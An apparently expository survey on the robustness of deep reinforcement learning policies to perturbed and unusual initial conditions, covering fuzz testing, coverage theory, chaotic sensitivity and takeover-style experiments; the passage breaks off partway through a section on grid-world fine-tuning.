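# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning policies to perturbed and unusual initial conditions

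## Initial conditions, policies and what counts as a failure

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to make a sequence of decisions, such as how to move a robot's joints or steer a car. The trained network is called the policy, and it chooses each action based on what the agent observes. Researchers usually score a policy by its average performance over many attempts, but a policy with a good average can still fail on some of them, for example through a fall or a collision. Some of these failures depend on the initial condition, which is everything fixed before the first action, including the agent's position and speed, the terrain, and the placement of objects and other agents. A policy is robust to initial conditions if it still works when they are rare or slightly different from those in training.

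### The decision process and the policy

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. A transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function $r$ gives the step a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (Mehra, Capone and Schneider, 2025) adds a horizon $H$ that limits the number of steps, a discount factor $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of later rewards, and a start distribution $p_0$ that gives the probability of each initial state.

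An episode is one run from a first state until success, failure or the horizon. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state (a deterministic policy always picks the same one), and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

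$$J_{p_0}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad s_0\sim p_0$$

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, often with hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights. The simulator draws an initial state from $p_0$. The network chooses actions with some randomness, to try different actions, and the training algorithm records the states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions with higher estimated returns more likely. This loop repeats for thousands of episodes or more.

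The start distribution determines how much each initial state counts in that formula. If success scores 300 points and failure scores −100, with no discounting, a start that occurs once in 100,000 episodes and always leads to failure lowers the expected return by 0.004 points. Training therefore provides almost no incentive to fix the failure and few opportunities to do so. Mehra and colleagues point out that $p_0$ can give little weight to important states simply because the policy seldom visits them. They also note that performing well from $p_0$ does not imply performing well from a broader start distribution, since a policy that starts elsewhere may pass through different states throughout the episode.

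*Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025) starts each training episode of a two-legged robot on terrain chosen at random from hills, slopes and several kinds of stairs and steps. It draws the robot's initial pose from a normal distribution centred on standing with both feet down. Testing uses the same randomisation, which makes it a fair check of average performance but gives little information about poses or terrains outside this start distribution.

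### A walking robot and its test oracle

BipedalWalker, a small simulated robot with two legs, is often used for this kind of testing. The Farama Foundation's official documentation page, *Bipedal Walker*, gives the rules. An action is four numbers, the motor speeds at the hips and knees. An observation is 24 numbers: the body's angle and speeds, the joints' positions and speeds, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten laser distance readings of the terrain. The observation doesn't include coordinates, so the policy has no map of what lies beyond the lasers' range. Walking to the far end earns a little over 300 points, and falling loses 100. The harder of the two versions adds obstacles such as stumps and pits, and a policy solves it by scoring 300 points within 2,000 steps.

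The robot always begins upright at the left end, so only the terrain varies between episodes. Terrain counts as an initial condition, even though the robot reaches most of it much later, because it belongs to the context in a contextual Markov decision process. This formalism, which *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses, splits the state into a part that changes during the episode and a context that the environment draws at the start and then keeps fixed.

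Much of the work on finding bad terrains comes from fuzz testing, a software-testing technique that makes many small random changes to inputs and keeps the promising ones to change further. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applied it to policies of this kind. For BipedalWalker, the test input is a list of 15 numbers. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes each number as an integer from 0 to 3 that stands for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. There are therefore $4^{15}$ possible lists, or a little over a billion.

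*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) describes a test case in three stages. The tester sets the environment to the chosen initial state, runs the policy, and passes the outcome to a test oracle, the rule that determines whether the episode counts as a failure. Mazouni and Gotlieb also fix the simulator's random seed so that the same 15 numbers always produce the same walk; otherwise, a terrain might cause a fall in one run but not in another.

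In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), the oracle for the walker reports a failure if the robot falls within 300 steps. A robot that stood still for 300 steps would pass, and so would one that fell at step 301. Some oracles also require the agent to complete its task. In the same study's simulated driving task, a car fails if it collides or has not arrived after 200 steps. Failure counts under different oracles therefore measure different things, which matters when comparing papers.

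An oracle based on outcomes, such as a fall or a crash, is a better choice than one that flags individual odd decisions, because policies recover from many bad decisions. Pang and colleagues tested this on a driving policy. They took 1,000 ten-second drives of 100 frames each and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing one frame per drive never caused a crash, and forcing half of all frames caused a crash in only 11.5% of the drives.

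Average scores are a poor substitute for an oracle. Stable Baselines3's *TQC Agent playing BipedalWalkerHardcore-v3*, the data sheet for a freely available policy trained on the harder version, reports a mean reward of 208 ± 121. A mixture of full walks and early falls would produce figures like these, but so would other mixtures. The policy was trained for two million steps. At up to 2,000 steps an episode, that could be as few as a thousand terrains, though early falls would have raised the number.

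### Five disturbances

Papers define robustness in different ways. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, classifies disruptions by whether they affect observations, actions, rewards or the environment's dynamics. A different classification is more useful for studying initial conditions.

- A rare start inside the training distribution. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, starting each episode from a randomly drawn standing pose. After 300,000 training episodes it still fell about once in every 110,000, from poses drawn in the ordinary way.
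- A start outside the training distribution. In the cooking game Overcooked, every counter is empty when play begins. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, put an onion or a dish on a counter before the first move, and well-trained agents lost much of their reward.
- An observation perturbation, which changes what the policy receives and leaves the true state of the world as it was. Kang and colleagues cite MARLSafe, a method that computes small changes to the agents' inputs so as to make their best actions less likely.
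- A hostile opponent. Another method they cite, ARTS, turns some members of a team of agents into antagonists, and the rest have to cope.
- Changed dynamics, where the same action in the same state now has different results. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) gives gravity and friction as examples.

Robustness to initial conditions concerns both rare and unfamiliar starting states. As Wang and Liu remark, most of the literature on adversarial attacks studies perturbations to something other than the initial state, usually observations. Many of the methods used to study initial conditions still come from that literature, such as following the policy's gradients to search for the worst input, or training against an adversary.

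In practice, perturbing observations requires access to the agent while it runs, whereas moving an onion takes a single action beforehand. The policy then receives accurate observations of a kitchen it has not encountered before. Wang and Liu also require that the altered kitchen be reachable from the normal one by ordinary play. An onion on a counter meets this requirement because the agents can put one there themselves.

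The boundary between initial conditions and dynamics is less clear. Gravity, like terrain, is set before the first action and stays fixed, and the contextual framework treats the two identically. The division is partly a convention that counts terrain and objects as part of the situation, and gravity and friction as part of the rules for how it develops. The distinction still matters for what a policy can learn, because a policy that has practised from every possible start under one set of rules has no practice under another. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even small adversarial changes to the dynamics can make a policy fail catastrophically.

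Whether a start lies inside or outside the training distribution depends on what the policy was trained on. *TRACED* (2025) describes the easier version of BipedalWalker as having only gentle slopes, with no stairs, pits or stumps. Any staircase is therefore a distribution shift for a policy trained on that version, meaning a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it now meets. A policy trained on the harder version meets staircases routinely, and only some unusually difficult sequences of obstacles are rare. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the loss from such a shift as a generalisation gap, which is performance in the training contexts minus performance in the test contexts.

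### Solvable initial conditions

An initial condition is solvable if some policy could succeed from it, and a failure counts against the tested policy only if it starts from a solvable condition. For example, a car that starts one metre from a wall and is driving towards it at 100 km/h will crash under any policy, because it would need about 40 metres to stop when braking at 1 g.

Any policy can look terrible if testers count failures from starts that no policy could survive. A search program rewarded for finding crashes will favour such starts, for example one metre from a wall, and retraining the policy on them would be wasted effort. Pang and colleagues therefore count a crash as a bug only if it began from a "valid and solvable" start, and they design their tests to guarantee one. Their simulated car begins at a standstill among traffic that will not run into it, so it can always avoid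 a crash by staying put. Their walker gets a stretch of flat ground between obstacles. Where there is no such guarantee, testers can run a second policy from the same start to see whether it copes.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use a more precise version of this idea. A state is safe if a safe policy exists from it, and a fault is an action that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Every crash from a safe start therefore contains at least one fault. The car at the wall crashes without a fault because its initial state is already unsafe. Deciding safety exactly can be slow, however. They show that one leading algorithm, fast on its usual benchmarks, takes exponential time in the worst case, and they offer a replacement that does not.

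Outside simple benchmarks, it is often hard to tell whether the policy or the initial condition is responsible for a failure. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) reports tests of a robot arm that uses a library of learned skills. A scripted planner also failed on two of the drawer layouts tested, so the paper does not attribute every failure to the learned skills. However, the planner's failure does not prove that those layouts are impossible, since another method might open the drawer.

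The condition that "some policy could succeed" does not limit what that policy can observe. The walker's policy receives 24 numbers, ten of them laser readings, and no map. A terrain might be passable for a policy that knew every pit in advance but impassable for any policy limited to those 24 numbers. The terrain would still count as solvable by the definition, though it would be a little unfair to count a failure there against the walker's policy.

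### Existence, frequency and variety

We can ask whether a policy fails from any initial condition, how often it fails, and how varied its failures are. These are separate questions, and answering one may leave the others unanswered.

A single fall from a solvable start shows that the policy can fail from such starts. Showing that it never does is far harder. With a billion terrains, some starts will always be untested, and passing tests don't rule out failures there, so this requires a proof that covers every solvable start.

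How often is a matter of probability, and it needs a start distribution before it means anything. Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of an episode as $c(x,Z)$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, where $x$ is the initial condition and $Z$ collects all the other randomness. The failure rate is then

$$p=\mathbb{E}[c(X,Z)],\qquad X\sim P_X$$

where $P_X$ is the stated start distribution. Change $P_X$ and the same policy has a different failure rate. The walking policy that Kang and colleagues test, with 690,000 weights, fails on 1.6% of random terrains. If that rate holds with all the 15-number lists equally likely, some 17 million of them bring it down, and a tester will run into one within the first hundred or so tries. The humanoid is another matter. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, a thousand random trials have less than a 1% chance of turning up a single one, which is why estimating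 small failure rates takes special methods.

The variety of failures matters to whoever has to repair the policy. Mazouni and colleagues argue against simply collecting as many failures as possible, since a hundred near-identical car crashes may reveal no more than one. Kang and colleagues report the number of crashes separately from their variety, which they measure by grouping similar test inputs and similar trajectories. In one group from a sample of the walker's falls, the robot fell forward after an unstable step at low speed, and in another it tipped backwards after failing to regain its footing. Coverage measures how much of some space (inputs, states visited or neuron activations) the tests have reached.

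The number of failures found by a search is easily mistaken for a failure rate. If a fuzzer finds a thousand falls by making small changes to one bad terrain, it has shown that failing starts exist. But the count is weak evidence of how often the robot falls, because the fuzzer did not draw those terrains from the start distribution, and the same pit may have caused all the falls.

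## Theory of how performance depends on the initial condition

### Average-case and worst-case objectives

Training maximises expected return over the start distribution, so a policy can have a high average return and still fail from some starts. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally likely starts, and a policy scores 100 from 999 of them and 0 from the last. Its mean score is 99.9, but it will score 0 every time if an adversary chooses the start.

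Let $V^\pi(s)$, the value of state $s$, be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when an episode starts there. The two objectives are

$$\text{average case: }\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{worst case: }\ \max_\pi\ \min_{s_0\in S_0} V^\pi(s_0)$$

where $S_0$ is the set of starts open to the adversary. It should contain only solvable starts, because a single hopeless one would drag every policy down to the same score. The two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders. A second policy that scores 99 from all 1,000 starts loses on the average, 99 to 99.9, but wins the worst case by 99 to 0.

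A classical theorem guarantees a policy that is best from every start, provided it observes the full state and can choose its action in each state independently. A neural network of limited size may have to perform worse from one start to perform better from another, and so may a walker that observes only 24 numbers rather than the full state. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the best policy in a restricted class for one start distribution may do badly under another. A policy can therefore keep failing from some start either because the network cannot do better there without doing worse elsewhere, or because training never fixed the failure. Most of the theory concerns training.

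### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford's main tool compares two policies from the same start. It needs two more quantities. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much more return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ straight away. The visitation distribution $d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in $s$ after starting in $s_0$, with later steps discounted. In the notation of Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, the lemma is

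$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi'}(s_0)=\sum_{s}\frac{d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi'}(s,a)$$

Let $\pi'$ be the trained policy and let $\pi$ be an optimal policy $\pi^*$. The left side is then how far the trained policy's expected return from $s_0$ falls short of the optimal one. The right side is an average, over the states the optimal policy visits from $s_0$, of how much its actions would gain over the trained policy's behaviour. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$, converts that average into a total. The lemma follows from writing the return of $\pi$ as a discounted sum of rewards, then adding and subtracting $V^{\pi'}$ at every step so that the terms telescope. It holds exactly for any two policies.

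How far a policy falls short of the optimal policy depends on the states the optimal policy visits, but training collects data from the states the current policy visits. A policy can therefore have almost no room to improve in the states it visits and still be far from optimal.

### Coverage and the mismatch coefficient

Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $\mu$ be the start distribution used in training and $\rho$ the one that matters in use. The distribution mismatch coefficient is

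$$D_\infty=\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The numerator is the share of time an optimal policy spends in $s$ when its starts come from $\rho$, and the denominator is the probability that a training episode begins in $s$. The bound on the shortfall is

$$V^{*}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{D_\infty}{1-\gamma}\,G$$

Here $V^*(\rho)$ is the highest achievable mean return over starting states drawn from $\rho$, $V^\pi(\rho)$ is the trained policy's mean return over the same distribution, and $G$ is the largest gain that any change of policy could still give, as estimated from the training gradient. $G$ is close to zero when training has converged.

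Suppose an optimal policy spends 1% of its time in a state that begins one training episode in 100,000, and no other state has a higher ratio of these two frequencies. Then $D_\infty$ is 1,000. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the remaining gradient gain is 0.001, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 100. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, that is the whole range of possible returns, so the bound guarantees nothing.

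In this theory, coverage is how well the training distribution covers the states a good policy visits, so a small $D_\infty$ means good coverage. States that a good policy never enters do not count toward coverage, though they do in software testing.

A simple example shows the effect of poor coverage. An agent moves left or right along a row of five cells, A to E, and earns a reward on reaching E. Every training episode starts in C. The untrained policy moves left from A and B slightly more often than right, and moving left from A leaves the agent in A. Early in training, random moves sometimes take the agent into B. Once the policy learns to go right from C, these visits stop, and so does learning in A and B, because the gradient for each state is proportional to how often the policy visits it. The finished policy does well from C, but if an episode starts in A, the agent mostly tries to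 move left and stays where it is. Since $\mu(\text{A})=0$, the coefficient for a test that starts in A is infinite.

Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which learning at one state makes the agent visit the other less often. The share of time the agent spends in the second state falls from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, and performance plateaus for a long time.

If training starts are spread evenly over the five cells, $D_\infty$ is at most 5. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives the general rule that the mismatch cannot exceed the number of states when the starting distribution is uniform. This bound is useless for a walking robot, which has infinitely many states because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

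The coefficient is also pessimistic because it ignores the practice a policy gets in states where episodes never begin. A walker, for example, never starts in mid-stride but is often in mid-stride during training. A tighter version of the bound divides by how often the trained policy visits a state, rather than how often episodes begin in it. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves that this kind of mismatch is always finite if we leave out unreachable states, because a policy with some randomness sometimes visits every reachable state.

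A finite mismatch can still be enormous. Agarwal and colleagues study a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each. Episodes start at one end, and the only reward is at the other. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the mismatch grows like $4^H$. With $H=1{,}000$, the gradient is below $10^{-119}$, so training would look finished even though the policy's return is at least 125 points short of the best.

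Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound without the coefficient $D_\infty$ for natural policy gradient, which rescales each update. The algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates. The proof assumes exact gradients and separate parameters for each state. When a more limited policy class introduces approximation error, the bound includes that error multiplied by $D_\infty$. Exact gradients are also a large assumption, because estimating them from samples can take very long. On a 50-state chain where two of three actions lead backwards, Kakade and Langford calculate that a random policy needs about $10^{15}$ steps to first reach the goal.

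### Compounding error

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner gets no practice in states the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the resulting loss in performance in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each state on the expert's path, and a wrong step loses at most one point. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarises the result: over an episode of $H$ steps, the loss is at most of the order of $\min\{H,\epsilon H^2\}$.

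The loss grows roughly with the square of the episode length $H$ when the learner cannot recover from a mistake. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the learner then loses one point on that step and each later one, or $H-t+1$ points in total. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the expected loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the episode's length nearly quadruples the loss. If the learner recovered immediately after every mistake, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

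In imitation learning, a perturbed start acts like a mistake made before the first step, because it puts the learner off the expert's path with the whole episode remaining. Policies trained by reinforcement learning are better prepared because they train in the states their own mistakes lead to. But this training only covers recovery from mistakes made in episodes that begin at the training starts.

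Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give imitation learners a similar advantage by seeking a policy that performs well on the observations its own behaviour produces. This requires an expert who can say what to do in those states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that even access to such an expert does not help in the worst case.

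More recent results differ for discrete and continuous actions. For discrete actions, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which changing the training loss was enough to remove the harmful dependence on episode length. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with episode length, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. These are lower bounds for problems built to be hard, and a particular robot may do much better. The action-chunking paper's remedies are to commit to several actions at a time and to collect more exploratory demonstrations.

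### Sensitive dependence on the start

Small differences between starts can also grow because of how the policy and the environment interact. Run a deterministic policy from two almost identical starts and measure the distance between the trajectories. If $\delta_0$ is the initial difference and $\delta_t$ the difference after $t$ steps, then

$$\|\delta_t\|\approx e^{\lambda t}\,\|\delta_0\|$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. The maximal exponent describes the direction in which differences grow fastest, in the limit of tiny perturbations and long runs. If it is negative, the trajectories converge and the perturbation stops mattering. If it is positive but the trajectories stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic.

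Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for three training algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks. They trained each algorithm three times on each task, then tracked perturbations of size $10^{-4}$ over 1,000 steps from 20 ordinary starts per policy.

On the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents and Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones. On the four harder tasks, with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. The exponents were zero with no control, so the sensitivity came from the policies' control of the robots. In one case, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made its motion diverge after about 50 steps and noticeably changed its total reward.

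Dreamer V3's exponent on the walking task was 0.161. At that rate, a difference of $10^{-4}$ grows to 1 in about 57 steps. This can happen without the robot falling, since two healthy walks half a stride apart also count as diverged, and the policies in this study had high average rewards.

As a remedy, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to the training of Dreamer V3, which learns a model that predicts what happens next. The penalty grows when three predictions from the same state disagree. The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but stayed positive on six. On the walking task it fell only to 0.141, which delays the divergence by about nine steps. The modified policies coped better with noisy observations on four of six tasks, but that test did not measure robustness to altered starts.

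A later method, from *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), does much better. The paper argues that chaos arises because rewards leave parts of the state unconstrained. The reward for humanoid walking, for example, covers the torso's height, angle and speed but barely constrains the limbs. The method runs a trained policy from 128 starts, keeps the trajectory with the highest reward, and retrains the policy to follow it. For SAC on humanoid walking, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003, and the mean reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940.

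The results for PPO, another training algorithm, were weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On the walker's walking task, the exponent rose slightly and the reward fell from 961 to 904. On humanoid walking, PPO had a low exponent of 0.012 before any retraining, but its reward was 28 out of 1,000, which shows that a humanoid can be very stable while barely walking. Young and Pugeault caution that starts far from those used to choose the reference trajectory may converge poorly.

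### Rough returns and their effect on training

Divergence between trajectories matters to the return only if it grows faster than discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards. Each step multiplies the differences by $e^\lambda$ and the reward's weight by $\gamma$, so this happens when $\lambda>-\ln\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is about 0.01, and every exponent that Young and Pugeault reported for unmodified Dreamer V3 is above it.

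Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, prove what can happen beyond the threshold. For two starts a small distance $\delta$ apart, the guarantee on the difference in value weakens to

$$|V^\pi(s_0')-V^\pi(s_0)|\le C\,\delta^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

where $C$ is a constant. For an exponent of 0.161, $\alpha$ is about 0.06. Making the perturbation a million times smaller then shrinks the bound by a factor of only about 2.4. Below the threshold, the bound shrinks in proportion to the perturbation.

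In their simplest example, the state is a single number. The policy doubles it at every step (any factor above 1 would work) until it reaches a limit of 1, and the penalty at each step is the state's absolute value. If the state starts at exactly 0, the total penalty is 0. If it starts at one millionth, it reaches the limit in 20 steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the total penalty is about 83 out of a maximum of 100.

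The same exponent $\alpha$ governs how the return responds to changes in the policy's weights. Training relies on the gradient with respect to those weights, which may not exist where the return is this rough. In experiments with the acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and a one-legged hopper, Wang and colleagues found that the return became rougher as the discount factor $\gamma$ rose towards 0.99. Lowering $\gamma$ smooths the return but makes the policy short-sighted. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) reports that random actions during training also smooth the return, but that on some tasks, such as flying a quadrotor, they remove the narrow peak where the best policy lies.

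The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, infinite episodes and dynamics without jumps. It limits how rough the return can be but doesn't prove that it is rough. For example, if every step gives the same reward, the return is smooth however chaotic the motion is. In finite episodes with differentiable dynamics, the return is always smooth in the mathematical sense, but it may still be very sensitive to the initial state. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, derive a bound on this sensitivity that grows exponentially with episode length.

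They also show that, with enough noise in the environment, two neighbouring starts can have almost the same distribution of returns, and so almost the same average, even though individual episodes diverge. This argument fails for a chaotic system that is deterministic and fully observed. Fixing the simulator's random seed, as Mazouni and Gotlieb do, removes this noise, so passing a test from one start may be weak evidence about neighbouring starts.

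### Predicting which start will fail

None of these results identifies the start from which a given network will fail. The mismatch coefficient depends only on the environment, the two start distributions and an optimal policy, so two networks trained with different random seeds have the same $D_\infty$ even if they fall over on different terrains. Calculating it requires knowing the states that an optimal policy visits, which is rarely possible for a task that needs deep reinforcement learning.

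The imitation bounds turn an average error rate into a limit on total loss, but they do not identify the states where the errors occur. Lyapunov exponents do depend on the particular network, but they measure how fast trajectories separate, which can happen without a fall. Measuring the exponent at a particular start also requires running the policy from there, which already shows whether it falls. Finding the starts from which a particular network fails therefore takes experiments, a search, or a proof about that network's weights.

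## Experiments that start game and control agents in new states

To measure how much a policy depends on its initial state, researchers can keep the trained network fixed, change the initial state and compare the scores. The new states should be unfamiliar to the policy but still solvable. Ideally they are also about as hard as the old ones, because starting further from the goal lowers the score of even a robust policy.

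### Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers train agents on Atari 2600 games. The console had no source of randomness, so a game always begins in the same state, and the same button presses always have the same result. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with the Brute, a program that replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent. The experimenters then trained both agents again with the console repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. The Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's to 3,123.

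Varying the start is a milder way to discourage memorising. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before the policy takes over. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) describes a version with 0 to 30 steps. In a deterministic game, that gives at most 31 starts, all close to the usual one.

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents from human starts. For each of 49 games, they took 100 starting states from a professional player's games, let the agent play on from each, and counted only the score it earned from there. Most of these states should be solvable, since a professional had reached them, though some may come just before the player lost a life.

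DQN did much worse from human starts than from no-op starts. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the professional 100, its score fell from 43 to 7 in Alien and from 70 to slightly below 0 in Asterix. The drop in Breakout was proportionally much smaller, from 1,327 to 1,149. Going by the published scores, DQN's score fell in 43 games and rose in six. In seven games it did worse than the random agent, which never happened with no-op starts.

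The two tests also differ in length (up to 5 minutes of play with no-op starts, up to 30 with human starts), so the exact size of each drop doesn't mean much. But no-op starts clearly failed to reveal some weaknesses. Nair and colleagues' agent, which learned from 100 copies of the game at once, beat DQN in 31 games with no-op starts and in 41 with human starts. They suggest that it generalised better because it had seen many more states.

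### Simulated robots and training seeds

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) point out a similar problem with the standard simulated-robot tasks, which start the robot in a very narrow range of states. Their trained walker walked well if it began upright and close to its usual stride, but small perturbations made it fall. A swimming robot couldn't turn after they changed its heading. The policies scored about as well as neural networks but were linear or nearly linear, so this brittleness does not require a deep network.

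They also trained policies from more varied starts, and robots using these policies travelled farthest after a disturbance. For the walker and the hopper, the disturbance was a half-second push during the episode, so only the swimmer's test, which turned the robot by up to 90 degrees, resembles a changed start. Some of the walker's training episodes began with the robot lying on the ground, and it learned to get up, so such starts are solvable, at least in their modified version of the task.

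*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained policies on varying numbers of random seeds and tested them on 100 others. Each seed fixes the simulator's random draws, and therefore the starting state. In simple control tasks, five to ten training seeds were enough for policies to do well on the test seeds. When policies had to work from natural images, a gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 seeds.

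These test starts come from the same distribution as the training starts, so they are no harder on average. There are also too few of them to reveal failures as rare as the humanoid falls that Uesato and colleagues found.

### The relay test

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) produces unfamiliar starting states that are almost certainly solvable. One agent, the "stranger", controls a robot for a while, and then the agent under test takes over. The robot, the physics and the task stay the same. The motivating case is a self-driving system that takes over from a human mid-drive and can assume little about the state of the car.

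They call a state $s$ controllable if some trajectory passes through it at a step $t$ such that

$$s_t=s,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} r_i \ \text{ is high},\qquad t\le T-L$$

where $T$ is the length of the trajectory and $L$ is the number of steps the test will run. In other words, someone has had a good run through this state, and the run lasted at least $L$ more steps. This is close to the definition of a solvable start, with a successful run as evidence. "High" has no fixed threshold. In practice they ran each stranger 200 times, kept the 100 runs with the highest returns and drew five states from each.

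The experiment used four simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. Each of four algorithms trained ten agents per robot, 160 in all, and every agent served as both a stranger and a test agent. The fourth algorithm was a version of PPO that trains policies to withstand perturbed observations. A test agent failed if the simulator ended the episode early, typically because the robot fell. The table gives average failure rates in per cent. Each range covers strangers from the four algorithms, and the last column shows how often the strangers themselves failed.

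| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 34–84 | 61–96 | 78–93 | 63–77 | 0.1–3.9 |
| Walker | 15–27 | 25–37 | 70–87 | 75–89 | 0–0.8 |
| Hopper | 24–33 | 20–44 | 57–70 | 37–44 | 0–0.9 |
| Ant | 2–3 | 8–10 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 0.6–1.3 |

Humanoid policies trained with PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary episodes but in 81.6% of episodes where they took over from other PPO humanoid policies, even though the policies differed only in their random seeds. The ant did far better, probably because its four legs make it hard to knock over. Training against perturbed observations helped the humanoid and the hopper in most pairings but not the walker, so robustness to perturbed observations did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar states.

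Lan and colleagues watched the robots to see what went wrong. Each agent held its upper body in its own fixed posture, and after a takeover it had to move the robot from the other agent's posture to its own without losing balance. A two-dimensional map of the states that six humanoid agents visited showed almost no overlap between agents, even those trained with the same algorithm. This is what the theory of the mismatch coefficient predicts, since good policies visit these states but the test agent had little or no practice in them.

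The failures were nearly all-or-nothing. When a SAC humanoid took over from another SAC agent and stayed up, it earned about as much as the other agent would have (2,733 against 2,743). The network's estimate of future reward also somewhat predicted failure. It averaged 590 on the agent's own states, 305 on other agents' states where the agent went on to succeed, and 103 where it failed, though the ranges overlap considerably.

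The 81.6% failure rate shows that the policy has learned to balance only along its usual path, and a shove or a rough landing could take it off that path. The figure doesn't predict how often a robot will fall if it always starts upright and runs alone, since that robot may never be in a posture reached by another agent. Lan and colleagues report that starting some training episodes from states the agent had previously visited cut most of SAC's failure rates by a factor of three or more.

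### Restarting in a different room

Lan and colleagues trained agents from scratch, whereas Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, studied what reinforcement learning does to a policy that can already do part of the task. Their agents follow instructions such as going to the red ball in MiniGrid and BabyAI, small grid worlds whose rooms contain keys, balls and doors. The researchers first trained the policy on expert demonstrations, then fine-tuned copies of it with several algorithms on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction.

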